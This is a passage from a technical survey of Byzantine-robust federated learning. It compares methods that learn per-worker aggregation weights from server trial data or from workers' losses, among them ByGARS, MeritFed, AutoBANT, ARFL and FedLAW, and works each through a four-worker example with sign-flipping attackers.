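Here ∇f̂(x⁺(w)) is the gradient the server would compute on its own data after taking the step. Giving worker i more weight lowers the trial loss if its update agrees with this gradient, meaning their inner product is positive, and raises the loss if the two disagree.

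FLTrust and Grad-BANT also compare each update with a gradient from the server, but they compute that gradient from the current model x, so it does not depend on the weights. The server's gradient at the trial point depends on all the weights. If worker 1 has all the weight in the example, the trial point is (0.5, 0.25) and the server's gradient there is (−0.5, 0.25). The inner product is 0.375 for worker 1 and 0.625 for worker 2, whose sideways component would correct worker 1's. A copy of worker 1's update would also score 0.375, because it would not correct that component. If worker 2 has all the weight instead, the scores of the two workers swap, even though their updates are unchanged.

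Weights on the simplex sum to 1, so one worker can gain weight only if another loses it. So at the solution, every worker with a positive weight has the same inner product, and no other worker has a larger one. The weights (½, ½, 0, 0) meet this condition. They give the trial point (0.5, 0), where the server's gradient is (−0.5, 0) and the inner products are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. The trial loss is 0.125, against 0.143 for FLTrust and 0.157 for BANT. Zeno reaches 0.125 only when b = 2.

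This solution gives no weight to worker 3, even though worker 3 is honest. Worker 3's inner product is positive, so its update would lower the trial loss if the server could add it on top of the others. But the weights must sum to one, so any weight for worker 3 would replace part of an update that goes twice as far towards the trial optimum. If worker 3 had sent (−1, 0) instead of (−0.5, 0), the server could have given it all the weight and reached the same loss of 0.125. On the simplex, an update's length matters as well as its direction, and a worker whose own loss is nearly at its minimum tends to lose weight because its gradient is short.

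### Searching over groups of workers

In a cruder version of the problem, the server only chooses a group of workers and averages their models equally. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, describe finding the best group as the goal but point out that the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of workers, reaching about 10³⁰ for 100 workers. Their server instead sorts the workers by their models' loss on the trusted data, lowest first. It adds models to the average in that order and stops when the averaged model's loss no longer falls.

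In the example, the server starts with worker 1, at a trial loss of 0.156. Adding worker 2 lowers the loss to 0.125, and adding worker 3 would raise it to 0.170, so the server stops with the best possible weights. However, it still takes the order from separate scores, so it can stop too early. Suppose a fifth worker sends a copy of worker 1's update and the server tries the copy before worker 2. The loss stays at 0.156, and the server stops without trying worker 2. A gradient step on the weights avoids this problem because it compares all the workers at the same trial point.

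### ByGARS and negative weights

Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, put no constraint on the weights, which they call reputation scores. The weights start at zero and carry over from one round to the next. In each round, the server repeats two steps k times:

1. Pseudo-update: compute the trial point x⁺ from the present weights, leaving the real model unchanged.
2. Meta-update: take a gradient step on every weight, w_i ← w_i + ηγ ⟨g_i, ∇f̂(x⁺)⟩.

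The server then uses the final weights to update the real model. By default, Regatti and colleagues used k = 3 and 250 trial examples. They also rescaled all updates to length 1, but the following numbers are calculated without this rescaling.

In the example with η = 1, the first pseudo-update leaves the trial point at (0, 0) because all the weights are zero. The inner products there are 1, 1, 0.5 and −1, so the weights become 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. After three repetitions they are 0.611, 0.611, 0.306 and −0.611. The model moves to (0.993, 0), and the trial loss falls to about 0.00002.

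Worker 4's negative weight corrects the direction of its reversed gradient, so the attacker's gradient helps train the model. But most of the gain over the simplex solution comes from taking a longer step. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0), which ignore worker 4, would reach the trial optimum exactly.

Negative weights matter more when honest workers are scarce. If all four workers in the example reversed their gradients, every set of weights on the simplex would make the model worse. The least bad choice would put all the weight on worker 3 and raise the trial loss from 0.5 to 0.781. ByGARS would learn four negative weights and do as well as it would without the attack. Regatti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with eight workers that all flipped the signs of their gradients. A defence that only discards bad updates would have had only the server's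 own data to train on, but ByGARS recovered the accuracy it had without an attack.

Suppose that worker i sends its true gradient multiplied by a random number with mean κ_i. An honest worker has κ_i = 1, a sign flipper has κ_i = −1, and a worker that sends pure noise has κ_i = 0. If all workers draw their data from the same distribution as the server, the average inner product between worker i's update and the server's gradient is κ_i times the squared length of the true gradient. The weight therefore takes the sign of κ_i. Multiplying the update by this weight introduces a second factor of κ_i, and because κ_i² is never negative, the worker's average contribution either points in the right direction or is zero.

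### One inner product per worker

ByGARS needs a new server gradient for each of its k repetitions, and the workers wait while the server computes them. Regatti and colleagues avoid the delay in a variant called ByGARS++, which evaluates the server's gradient only once per round, at the current model:

w_i ← (1 − η) w_i + η ⟨g_i, ∇f̂(x)⟩

The server first updates the model with the old weights, then computes the new ones while the workers run the next round. It computes one additional inner product per worker.

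In the example, the model does not move in the first round because the weights are still zero. With η = 0.5, the inner products 1, 1, 0.5 and −1 produce weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5 for the second round. The workers send the same updates again, and the model moves to (0.8125, 0), with a trial loss of 0.018.

The server now multiplies each update by a weight based on the worker's earlier update, which works only if the worker behaves consistently. If worker 4 sent its true gradient in the second round instead of flipping the sign, the negative weight would reverse it, and the trial loss would be 0.236. For this reason, Regatti and colleagues assume in their proofs that each attacker draws its multiplier from the same distribution throughout training.

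An inner product at the current model also doesn't measure how updates combine. In the ALIE attack from the first section, worker 4 sends about (−0.60, 0.41). Its inner product with the server's gradient is 0.60, higher than honest worker 3's 0.5, so ByGARS++ would give worker 4 more weight than worker 3. The exact solution on the simplex would give worker 4 no weight. In Regatti and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ByGARS++ failed when four of the eight workers used ALIE, while ByGARS, which uses the trial point instead of the current model, lost some accuracy but kept working.

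Negative weights are riskier when honest workers have different data. At (0.75, 0), worker 3's honest gradient is (0.25, 0), and a descent step along it moves the model towards worker 3's own optimum at (0.5, 0). The server's gradient there is (−0.25, 0), so the inner product is −0.0625. If this continues, worker 3's weight becomes negative, and the server uses worker 3's updates to push the model away from that optimum. FLTrust and BANT would just ignore those updates. Regatti and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the server and the workers all draw their data from one distribution.

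### MeritFed: training for one target worker

In *ByGARS*, the trial data represent everyone's data. In *Federated Learning Can Find Friends That Are Advantageous*, Tupitsa, Horváth and colleagues (2024) instead train the model for a single participant, the target worker. They have in mind a hospital that wants a good model for images from its own scanners. Other hospitals may have similar scanners, very different ones or bad intentions, and the target does not know which.

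They begin with a problem that looks past the next step. With worker 1 as the target, it reads

minimise f_1(x*(w)) over w on the simplex, where x*(w) minimises w_1 f_1(x) + … + w_n f_n(x)

This is a bilevel problem, because one minimisation is nested inside another. The inner problem is to train a model to completion with fixed aggregation weights, and the outer problem is to find the weights whose trained model has the lowest loss on the trusted server data.

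The difficulty lies in the derivative of the outer loss with respect to a weight, known as the hypergradient. At the finished model x*(w), the weighted gradients cancel. Raising w_i slightly upsets the balance by a multiple of ∇f_i, and the minimum must shift to restore it. How far it shifts depends on the curvature of the weighted loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives H. Working this out gives

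∂f_1(x*(w)) / ∂w_i = −⟨H⁻¹ ∇f_i(x*(w)), ∇f_1(x*(w))⟩

Evaluating this formula requires the finished model x*(w), which takes many rounds of communication to approximate and changes whenever the weights change. It also requires the inverse of H, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Tupitsa and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, Target-Aware Weighted Training, whose theory includes a hypergradient of this kind. In practice, its designers advise replacing the formula with the angle between each worker's gradient and the target's, which means each worker is again scored separately.

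MeritFed (merit-based federated learning) chooses the weights that minimise the loss after a single step, f_1(x − γ Σ w_i g_i). The derivative with respect to w_i is −γ⟨g_i, ∇f_1(x⁺)⟩, where x⁺ is the trial point reached by that step. This resembles the hypergradient, with the trial point in place of the finished model and the number γ in place of H⁻¹. It contains no second derivatives because the workers have already computed their updates at x, so the updates stay fixed while the server varies the weights. The trial point is therefore a linear function of w, and its derivative with respect to w_i is −γg_i.

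The shortcut is short-sighted, but the server chooses new weights in every round, so it can correct an early choice later. Tupitsa and colleagues saw this in a test on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers. The target had images from three of the ten classes. Ten workers had a mixture of those classes and three others, and nine had only other classes. In the first few steps, all 20 workers got nearly equal weights, even those that shared no class with the target, because almost any gradient points roughly the right way when the model is far from the optimum. Later the weights separated. The ten similar workers kept their weights to the end when 99% of their images came from the target's classes, but when only half did, the workers eventually stopped being useful and their weights fell.

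### Why a target needs other workers

The bilevel problem has a trivial solution, which is to give the target worker all the weight, because training on the target's true loss alone is optimal for the target. Other workers help only because the target has limited data and noisy gradients.

Tupitsa and colleagues show the trade-off with a simple task, estimating the mean of a ten-dimensional distribution. Five of the 150 workers, including the target worker, had samples from that distribution. Another 95 had samples from a distribution whose mean was off by μ in every coordinate, and the other 50 had samples from a third distribution. Each worker used batches of 100.

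Averaging the batches of the five matching workers leaves a squared error of about 0.02, all from noise. Averaging all 100 workers in the first two groups reduces the noise to 0.001 but adds a bias of about 9μ². With μ = 0.001, the bias is negligible and the extra workers cut the error about twentyfold. With μ = 0.1, the bias is 0.09, which outweighs the reduction in noise. MeritFed's results followed this pattern. For small μ it beat an ideal method that was given the identities of the five matching workers, and for μ = 0.1 the two performed about equally. A defence that sorts workers into good and bad would have missed the gain from the 95 workers that differed slightly from the target.

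MeritFed makes no assumption about what workers outside the target's group send, although it was not designed primarily as a defence. It still worked in a version of the same task where 50 of 55 workers were malicious.

The server also needs a way to evaluate the target's loss. The target can provide a separate validation set as the trial data, or it can keep its data and report only losses. In the second case, the server moves the weights a little in a random direction and then a little in the opposite direction, asks the target for the loss at both points, and estimates the slope from the difference. The target never sees another worker's gradient. In further tests, Tupitsa and colleagues reused the target's training data to choose the weights and got almost the same results as with a separate validation set.

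### Mirror descent on the simplex

An ordinary gradient step would take the weights off the simplex. MeritFed and AutoBANT use mirror descent, which replaces the usual squared distance between old and new weights with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(w ‖ w_old) = Σ w_i ln(w_i / w_i,old)

Let h_i = −γ⟨g_i, ∇f̂(x⁺)⟩ be the derivative from above. Each step picks the point on the simplex that minimises

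η Σ h_i w_i + KL(w ‖ w_old)

The first term rewards weights that lower the trial loss, and the second penalises large changes. To solve this, introduce a multiplier λ for the condition that the weights sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to w_i to zero:

η h_i + ln(w_i / w_i,old) + 1 + λ = 0

So w_i equals w_i,old exp(−ηh_i) times a constant that is the same for every worker. Choosing the constant so that the weights sum to one gives

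w_i = w_i,old exp(ηγ⟨g_i, ∇f̂(x⁺)⟩) / Σ_j w_j,old exp(ηγ⟨g_j, ∇f̂(x⁺)⟩)

The server multiplies each weight by an exponential factor, which exceeds 1 for updates that agree with its gradient, and then rescales. In the example, equal weights lead to the trial point (0.1875, 0), where the server's gradient is (−0.8125, 0). With η = 1, one step works out as follows:

| Worker | Inner product at the trial point | Factor | New weight |
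| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8125 | 1.501 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.8125 | 1.501 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 1.225 | 0.250 |
| 4 | −0.8125 | 0.666 | 0.136 |

If the server stopped here, the model would move to (0.301, 0) and the trial loss would be 0.244, which is lower than the 0.330 from plain averaging but higher than the loss from the honest average. Tupitsa and colleagues ran ten steps per round in most of their tests. In this example, ten steps would lower the trial loss to 0.138 and worker 4's weight to 0.001.

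Worker 4's weight never reaches zero, because each mirror descent step multiplies it by an exponential, which is always positive. The weights therefore approach the exact solution (½, ½, 0, 0), which lies on the edge of the simplex, but never reach it. Multiplication also keeps a weight at zero if it starts there, so the server has to start every worker with a positive weight.

The more damage an attacker's update does, the faster the attacker loses weight, so attackers whose updates conflict only mildly with the server's gradient keep their weight longest. Suppose worker 4 sends (42.5, 0), the vector that moved the model to (−5, 0) under plain averaging. At that trial point the server's gradient is (−6, 0), and worker 4's factor is exp(−127.5). One step reduces its weight to less than 10⁻⁵⁶, and the trial loss after the round is 0.138. This larger attack therefore does less harm than the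 ordinary sign flip, which left the loss at 0.244 after one step.

Other ways of keeping the weights on the simplex can make some of them exactly zero. FedAOT, a defence from *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Das and Sen, 2026), takes one ordinary gradient step on the weights, keeps them non-negative and divides them by their sum. In the example, with η = 1 and negative values set to zero, this gives weights of 0.372, 0.372, 0.257 and 0. As in ByGARS++, the new weights take effect only in the next round.

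Das and Sen recommend another option for noisy or very uneven data, the softmax, which replaces each number by its exponential before dividing by the sum. Like mirror descent, it keeps every weight above zero. Their pseudocode applies it to the weights themselves in every round, which would pull them back towards equality: even (1, 0, 0, 0) would become (0.475, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175). The version described in their text avoids this by applying the softmax to a separate unconstrained number stored for each worker. They used plain division in their experiments.

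### AutoBANT

AutoBANT, the second method of Molodtsov and colleagues, drops BANT's momentum and the indicator that blocks harmful updates. In each round:

1. The server sends out x, and the workers return their updates g_i.
2. The server finds weights on the simplex that approximately minimise f̂(x − γ Σ w_i g_i), for example by mirror descent.
3. It moves the model with those weights.

The problem in step 2 depends only on the current updates, so a worker gets no extra weight for having behaved well in earlier rounds. Molodtsov and colleagues credit MeritFed and related work with the idea of optimising the weights, and step 2 solves the same problem as MeritFed.

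Without the indicator, the server cannot reject every update, because the weights must sum to one. If no combination improves the model, the server uses the least bad one, as in the earlier case where all four workers flipped their signs. AutoBANT therefore needs at least one honest worker in every round, and the server can fill this role by computing an update on its own data.

AutoBANT also inherits mirror descent's small positive weights. Molodtsov and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than BANT and SimBANT against random gradients and ALIE, which they attribute to these weights. In a model with many parameters, a random gradient is nearly at right angles to the server's gradient, so their inner product is close to zero. ByGARS starts the weight of a worker sending random gradients at zero and keeps it close to zero. Mirror descent starts it at 1/n and multiplies it by a factor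 close to 1, so the weight shrinks only because the honest workers' factors are larger.

Most neural networks are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient, so the trial point should be the model that this optimiser would produce. In a scaled version of AutoBANT, the server multiplies the combined update by the optimiser's scaling matrix P⁻¹, both when it searches for the weights and when it updates the model. The inner product for worker i becomes ⟨P⁻¹g_i, ∇f̂(x⁺)⟩. *Low-Resource Machine Translation through the Lens of Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) generalises MeritFed in the same way. It treats languages as workers, and the server weights their gradients to minimise a validation loss for a target language with little text.

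### The server's data decide who is useful

AutoBANT and MeritFed solve the same problem in each round but have different goals. Tupitsa and colleagues designed MeritFed to train a good model for the target worker, and its trial data come from that worker. Molodtsov and colleagues designed AutoBANT to train a good model for the average of all workers, but its trial data come from the server's own distribution. They therefore assume that the gradients of honest workers stay close to the average gradient. If that assumption is poor, AutoBANT still trains a good model, but for the server's data.

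In the example with exact weights, the model moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) in the first round and to (0.75, 0) in the second, with worker 3 at zero weight both times. In the third round, worker 3's honest gradient and worker 4's reversed gradient are both (0.25, 0). No rule that uses only the current updates and trial data can tell the honest worker with unusual data from the attacker. The server ignores both, and the model continues towards (1, 0), as it did under FLTrust.

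More representative trial data would change the outcome. Suppose the trial loss had its minimum at (0.833, 0), the honest workers' true average. The first two rounds would be the same. In the third, workers 1 and 2 would overshoot the new optimum by themselves, and the best weights would give 5/12 to each of them and 1/6 to workers 3 and 4 together. Starting from equal weights, mirror descent would approach 1/12 each for workers 3 and 4. The attacker would get as much weight as the honest worker because its update is equally useful in that round. A learned weight therefore measures how much an update helps reduce the trial loss in that round, not whether the worker is honest.

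Work without attackers also provides evidence that learned weights follow the server's data. In *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) learned weights on a server dataset with equal numbers of images from every class. Half of their 20 workers had similarly balanced data, and these workers received nearly all the weight in the first two rounds. If the server's images had come mostly from a few classes, workers with many images of those classes would probably have received more weight. Li and colleagues did test server data in which some classes were much rarer than others, and reported that the method still worked.

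Their method is also called FedLAW, but it differs from the later FedLAW of Parsa and colleagues, which looks ahead in the same way but uses the workers' own losses in place of trial data. The earlier method also lets the server multiply the averaged model by a learned factor, usually slightly below 1. Shrinking the parameters a little in every round acts like weight decay, a standard way to prevent overfitting. With the factor fixed at 0.93, a small network on CIFAR-10 reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for an ordinary average. Some of the benefit of optimising weights on server data can therefore come from shrinking the model's parameters rather than from choosing which workers to trust.

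Suitable trial data can be hard to obtain. Regatti and colleagues suggest public datasets, data that workers volunteer, or previously leaked data that are now public. Molodtsov and colleagues used 100 recordings from a public collection for a task with heart recordings from five other hospitals. Using a public collection avoids taking patients' data from the hospitals, but its recordings may differ from theirs.

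Nakai-Kasai and Wadayama (2026), in *Federated Learning with Hypergradient-based Online Update of Aggregation Weights*, argue that data reflecting the true distribution are often hard to prepare. They update the weights without any server data, using the workers' combined update as a stand-in for the gradient of the loss. In tests without attackers and with very uneven data, their method scored 88.2% on handwritten digits, against 85.8% for the earlier FedLAW, but 64.9% on CIFAR-10, against FedLAW's 70.3%. They attribute their wins to server data that did not match the true distribution. However, FedLAW's server data came from the same datasets as the rest of the data, with only ten images per class, so part of the mismatch may be small-sample error. The stand-in gradient would be a poor reference under attack, because the attackers contribute to it.

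At the other extreme, the server could hold a trusted sample from every worker. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) assumes this and chooses the workers' weights by minimising a loss on all these samples, subject to fairness constraints. Each sample can be small, for instance 0.5% of the worker's data, but it must come from the same distribution as those data. With a sample from every worker, the loss used to choose the weights would reflect worker 3's data too. However, every worker must hand over some of its data, and the server must be sure that those data are genuine.

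## Learning weights from the workers' own losses and gradients

A server without trial data can still ask the workers how well the model fits their data. Each worker computes its loss f_i(x) while training and can report that number along with its update. The server can then look for the weights that minimise the weighted sum

w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + … + w_n f_n(x)

This sum favours workers whose data the model already fits, whereas a trial loss favours workers whose updates improve the model on the server's data. Without further restrictions, the worker with the lowest loss would get all the weight, so the server needs another way to spread it.

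In the four-worker example, suppose worker 4 still reverses its gradient but reports its loss truthfully. At the starting model (0, 0), the four losses are 0.625, 0.625, 0.125 and 0.5. Worker 3's loss is low because its optimum happens to be close to the starting point.

### ARFL: a threshold on the loss

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, spread the weight with a penalty. Their method, ARFL, minimises

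Σ w_i f_i(x) + (λ/2) Σ w_i²/m_i

over the model x and the weights w on the simplex, where m_i is the number of training examples that worker i has. The penalty comes from a bound on the model's loss on new data. One term of that bound grows with the square root of Σ w_i²/m_i, which is large when the weights rely on only a few examples. The sum is smallest when each weight equals the worker's share of the data, so a very large λ gives FedAvg. With λ close to zero, the lowest-loss worker gets all the weight.

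For a fixed model, the best weights have an exact formula. At the solution, the derivative of the objective is the same number ν for every worker with a positive weight:

f_i(x) + λ w_i/m_i = ν, so w_i = m_i (ν − f_i(x)) / λ

A worker whose loss is ν or higher gets no weight. Suppose p workers fall below this threshold, with M_p examples between them and an average loss of f̄_p, counting each example equally. Because the weights sum to one,

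ν = f̄_p + λ/M_p

The server finds p by sorting the losses and taking the largest group of low-loss workers whose highest loss is below the group's own threshold. It then alternates between averaging the models with the current weights and recomputing the weights from the reported losses. Only some workers take part in each round, and the server uses the last reported loss for the others.

ARFL is designed to handle workers that train on corrupted data but otherwise follow the protocol. Li and colleagues assume that these workers do not collude and that the best model has a higher loss on their data than on clean data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, half of which had randomly shuffled labels, ARFL reached 69.7% accuracy, against 52.3% for a version of Krum and 47.0% for plain averaging. On handwritten characters, with each writer as a separate worker, it reached 81.4%, against 39.7% for plain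 averaging. With noisy images instead of wrong labels, all three methods did about equally well on CIFAR-10.

They set λ to the total number of examples when there was corruption and to 10,000 times that number when there was none. The larger value practically turns ARFL into FedAvg. ARFL's accuracy on clean data, 73.4% against 73.6% for FedAvg, therefore does not show how much accuracy an operator would lose by using the defence without knowing whether any data are corrupted.

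### When the loss reveals nothing

A small change to the example shows which attackers ARFL can catch. Suppose worker 4's data are corrupted, so that its loss is lowest at (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0). At the starting model, it honestly computes the gradient (1, 0), which is what the sign flipper sends, and its loss is also the same, 0.5. The server cannot distinguish the two attackers from the first round alone.

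Suppose the model is at (0.833, 0), the honest workers' average optimum. The corrupted worker's loss there is 1.68. If each worker has one example and λ = 4, the threshold is 1.44, so ARFL gives this worker no weight. But the sign flipper has good data, and its loss is 0.014, the lowest of the four. ARFL gives it a weight of 0.268, compared with 0.258 for worker 3 and 0.237 each for workers 1 and 2.

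A smaller λ makes this worse. With λ = 0.5, ARFL excludes honest workers 1 and 2 at the starting model and gives worker 3 a weight of 0.875 and worker 4 a weight of 0.125.

Judging workers by the size of their gradients has the same weakness. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization*, study networks in which workers exchange models with their neighbours, without a server. They train an initial model in the ordinary way, then lower the learning rate of each worker whose gradient at that model is large, because a good model should be near the minimum of every normal worker's loss. They prove that this can work as well as training on the normal workers alone, if fewer than half the workers are abnormal and all the normal ones share the same best model.

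Their method computes each learning rate by a formula, so it is closer to a trust score than to weight optimisation. It too covers only corrupted data. At (0.833, 0), the corrupted version of worker 4 has a gradient of length 1.83 and would stand out. The sign flipper's gradient has length 0.17, shorter than any honest worker's, so the server has to compare the directions of the updates to detect it.

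### FedLAW's objective

FedLAW (federated learning with learnable aggregation weights) uses both losses and directions. Parsa and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026. It is a different method from the earlier FedLAW of Li, Lin and colleagues, which needs server data.

FedLAW starts from the same weighted sum as ARFL:

minimise Σ w_i f_i(x) over x and w

It puts hard limits on the weights instead of using a penalty. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, at most s of them may be non-zero, and none may exceed the cap u. These conditions define the sparse capped simplex. The limit s excludes workers, and the cap stops a few workers from taking all the weight. Weights can meet these conditions only if su is at least 1.

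To exclude b workers, the server can set s = n − b. The tightest possible cap is then u = 1/(n − b). Since at most n − b workers can have nonzero weight, the weights sum to one only if exactly n − b workers have a weight of 1/(n − b) each. With this cap, FedLAW chooses which workers to include and weights them equally. In the example with b = 1, it would give three workers a weight of ⅓ each. A looser cap, such as ½, lets the weights of the included workers differ.

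The joint objective alone does not identify a sign flipper. With s = 3 and u = ⅓, the problem is to find three workers and a model with the lowest average loss. For the three honest workers, the lowest possible average is 0.111, at the model (0.833, 0). For workers 1, 3 and 4 it is 0.056, because worker 4's optimum lies between the other two. An exact solver would therefore include worker 4, which has a genuine loss function but sends sign-flipped updates.

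### Looking one step ahead

Parsa and colleagues rewrite the joint problem as a nested one:

minimise over w the value of (minimise over x the sum Σ w_i f_i(x))

Changing the order of the minimisations makes no difference to the solution. The difference comes from how they approximate the inner problem. They replace each loss with a simple quadratic built from the worker's update,

f_i(x) + ⟨g_i, y − x⟩ + ‖y − x‖²/(2γ)

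where y is the new model. The weighted sum of these quadratics is lowest at the trial point from the previous section, x⁺(w) = x − γ Σ w_i g_i. Putting that point into the original losses gives the problem for the weights:

minimise Φ(w) = Σ w_i f_i(x⁺(w)) over the sparse capped simplex

The approximation exposes the sign flipper because the trial point depends on the updates the workers actually send. If the server includes worker 4's reversed gradient, the model moves the wrong way and the losses of the included workers rise.

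AutoBANT uses the same trial point but evaluates it with a trial loss that does not depend on the weights. In FedLAW, the weights determine both the step and which workers' losses count in evaluating it. Parsa and colleagues describe this as a search for the group of workers whose combined update works best for that same group. A colluding majority could also be such a group, and the server cannot rule this out without trusted data. FedLAW therefore needs an honest majority, as the classical fixed rules do.

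The derivative of Φ has two terms because each weight appears in two places:

∂Φ/∂w_i = f_i(x⁺) − γ ⟨g_i, Σ_j w_j ∇f_j(x⁺)⟩

The first term is worker i's loss at the trial point. The second has the same form as the derivative in AutoBANT, but replaces the server's gradient with the weighted average of the workers' gradients at the trial point. A worker gains weight if its loss is low and if its update agrees with this average.

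### One round of FedLAW

FedLAW does not solve the problem for the weights exactly. It takes one gradient step on them in each round, starting from the previous round's weights. The weights start at 1/n. Computing the step requires losses and gradients at the trial point, so the server and the workers have to exchange messages twice per round:

1. The server sends out x, and each worker returns its update g_i.
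2. The server computes the trial point x̃ = x − γ Σ w_i g_i with its present weights and sends it out.
3. Each worker returns its loss f̃_i and a new update g̃_i, both computed at x̃.
4. The server takes the gradient step on the weights, which gives a number h_i for each worker.
5. It projects these numbers onto the sparse capped simplex to get the new weights.
6. It returns to x and moves the model with the new weights and the original updates g_i.

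Write G for the matrix whose columns are the updates g_i, G̃ for the matrix of the new updates g̃_i, and f̃ for the list of losses. The vector from step 4 is

h = w + γη GᵀG̃w − η f̃

where η is the weight step size. For a single worker, h_i is its old weight, plus γη times the inner product of its original update with the weighted average of the new updates, minus η times its loss.

Take η = 0.5 in the example. Equal weights lead to the trial point (0.1875, 0). The new honest updates there are (−0.8125, −0.5), (−0.8125, 0.5) and (−0.3125, 0), and worker 4 again reverses its gradient and sends (0.8125, 0). The average is (−0.281, 0). With s = 3 and u = ½, the round works out as follows:

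| Worker | Loss at the trial point | Inner product | h_i | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.281 | 0.093 | 0.277 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.281 | 0.093 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.141 | 0.261 | 0.445 |
| 4 | 0.330 | −0.281 | 0.015 | 0 |

The server drops worker 4, and the model moves to (0.389, 0). The trial loss, which the server has no access to here, falls to 0.187. The honest average would have lowered it to 0.170. The best weights for the trial loss, (½, ½, 0, 0), would have lowered it to 0.125 by also discarding worker 3, which FedLAW favours.

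Worker 4's loss is 0.125 lower than the losses of workers 1 and 2, which counts in its favour. The inner products outweigh this advantage only because γ is large enough. The losses and the inner products are both multiplied by η, but the inner products are also multiplied by γ. With γ = 0.1, the gap in the losses is still 0.125, but the difference in the inner products contributes only 0.071. Worker 4 would then rank above workers 1 and 2 in the first round, and the server would drop one of them instead. In this example, the ranking changes at γ ≈ 0.18.

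Parsa and colleagues argue that such mistakes correct themselves over later rounds, because giving a misaligned worker more weight makes its misalignment easier to detect. Their argument relies partly on the resilience theorem, whose error bound also contains the differences in the honest workers' losses divided by the step size.

### The projection

Step 5 finds the allowed weights closest to h. The server keeps the s largest entries of h, sets the other weights to zero, and then projects the kept entries onto the capped simplex. This solution is exact, even though the limit on the number of non-zero weights makes the allowed set non-convex, which usually makes such a problem hard.

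The largest entries are the right ones to keep, which we can see by swapping two workers' weights. Suppose a solution gives weight w_j > 0 to worker j and none to worker i, although h_i is larger than h_j. Moving that weight from j to i reduces the squared distance to h by 2w_j(h_i − h_j), so the first solution was not the closest.

Projecting onto the capped simplex means adding one number c to every kept entry and cutting off the results at 0 and u:

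w_i = min(u, max(0, h_i + c))

The server chooses c so that the weights sum to one. In the example, the three entries it keeps add up to 0.446, so c is 0.185. None of the resulting weights exceeds the cap of ½. If the cap were 0.4, worker 3 would get 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each.

Unlike the mirror descent in AutoBANT, this projection can make a weight exactly zero. A worker with zero weight can return later because the gradient step adds to the weights instead of multiplying them, but in practice returning can be difficult. If worker 4 becomes honest in the second round, its h is −0.014, while workers 1 and 2, which start with their old weights of 0.277, have an h of 0.201. The server excludes worker 4 again even though its update would now be useful. When the number of attackers is unknown, Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with s = n and lowering it gradually, so that the server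 does not exclude workers too early.

### A comparison that uses only the losses

To see what the gradient information adds, Parsa and colleagues built a baseline from block successive upper-bound minimisation (BSUM), a standard optimisation method. It alternates between choosing the weights that minimise Σ w_i f_i(x̃), with the trial point x̃ fixed, and updating the original model with those weights. Because the trial point no longer changes with the weights, choosing them is a linear problem. The solution assigns the maximum weight u to the worker with the lowest loss, then to the next lowest, and so on until the weights add up to one.

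In the example with a cap of ⅓, BSUM keeps workers 3 and 4 and either worker 1 or worker 2, so it discards an honest worker instead of the attacker. With a cap of ½, it discards both workers 1 and 2. The model then moves to (−0.125, 0), and the trial loss rises from 0.5 to 0.633. Worker 4's loss stays 0.125 below those of workers 1 and 2 wherever the model lies along the first axis, so BSUM never corrects the mistake, and the model keeps moving away from the optimum by 0.125 per round.

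BSUM did better in the real experiments. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with four attackers among ten workers, both methods eventually pushed the attackers' weights close to zero. FedLAW did so earlier under sign flipping, and it also trained a more accurate model. Under label flipping, the losses alone are enough to identify the attackers, so BSUM was at less of a disadvantage.

One likely reason BSUM caught the sign flippers is that their data differed from everyone else's. About 90% of each worker's images showed a single digit. A reversed gradient makes the model worse on the attacker's digit, so the loss the attacker truthfully reports rises. The same signal can penalise an honest worker whose digit the model has not yet learned.

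### Agreement and length

The first-order expansion of Φ shows what FedLAW rewards. If γ is small, each loss at the trial point is roughly f_i(x) − γ⟨g_i, Gw⟩, where Gw = Σ w_j g_j is the combined update. This treats every g_i as the gradient of the loss that worker i reports. Adding up the losses with their weights gives

Φ(w) ≈ Σ w_i f_i(x) − γ‖Gw‖²

The server therefore prefers weights that make the combined update long. To see where that length comes from, write the square as a double sum:

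‖Gw‖² = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ⟨g_i, g_j⟩

Each inner product equals ½(‖g_i‖² + ‖g_j‖² − ‖g_i − g_j‖²). Because the weights sum to one, the two squared lengths together contribute Σ w_i‖g_i‖², which leaves

‖Gw‖² = Σ_i w_i‖g_i‖² − ½ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ‖g_i − g_j‖²

With equal weights in the example, the right side is 0.938 − 0.797 = 0.141, which is the square of 0.375, the length of the combined update.

The main text of the FedLAW paper prints this identity with both signs reversed and without the factor ½. That version cannot be right, because if all the updates were equal, it would make the square of a length negative. The derivation in the paper's appendix has the correct signs, and substituting the correct identity gives

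Φ(w) ≈ Σ_i w_i (f_i(x) − γ‖g_i‖²) + (γ/2) Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ‖g_i − g_j‖²

The double sum penalises disagreement within the group. Krum uses distances in a similar way, but here the penalty follows from the losses and the model step. At the start of the example, the term f_i − γ‖g_i‖² happens to be zero for every worker, so only the disagreement is left. With weights of ⅓, the disagreement is 0.111 for the three honest workers and 0.389 for workers 1, 3 and 4.

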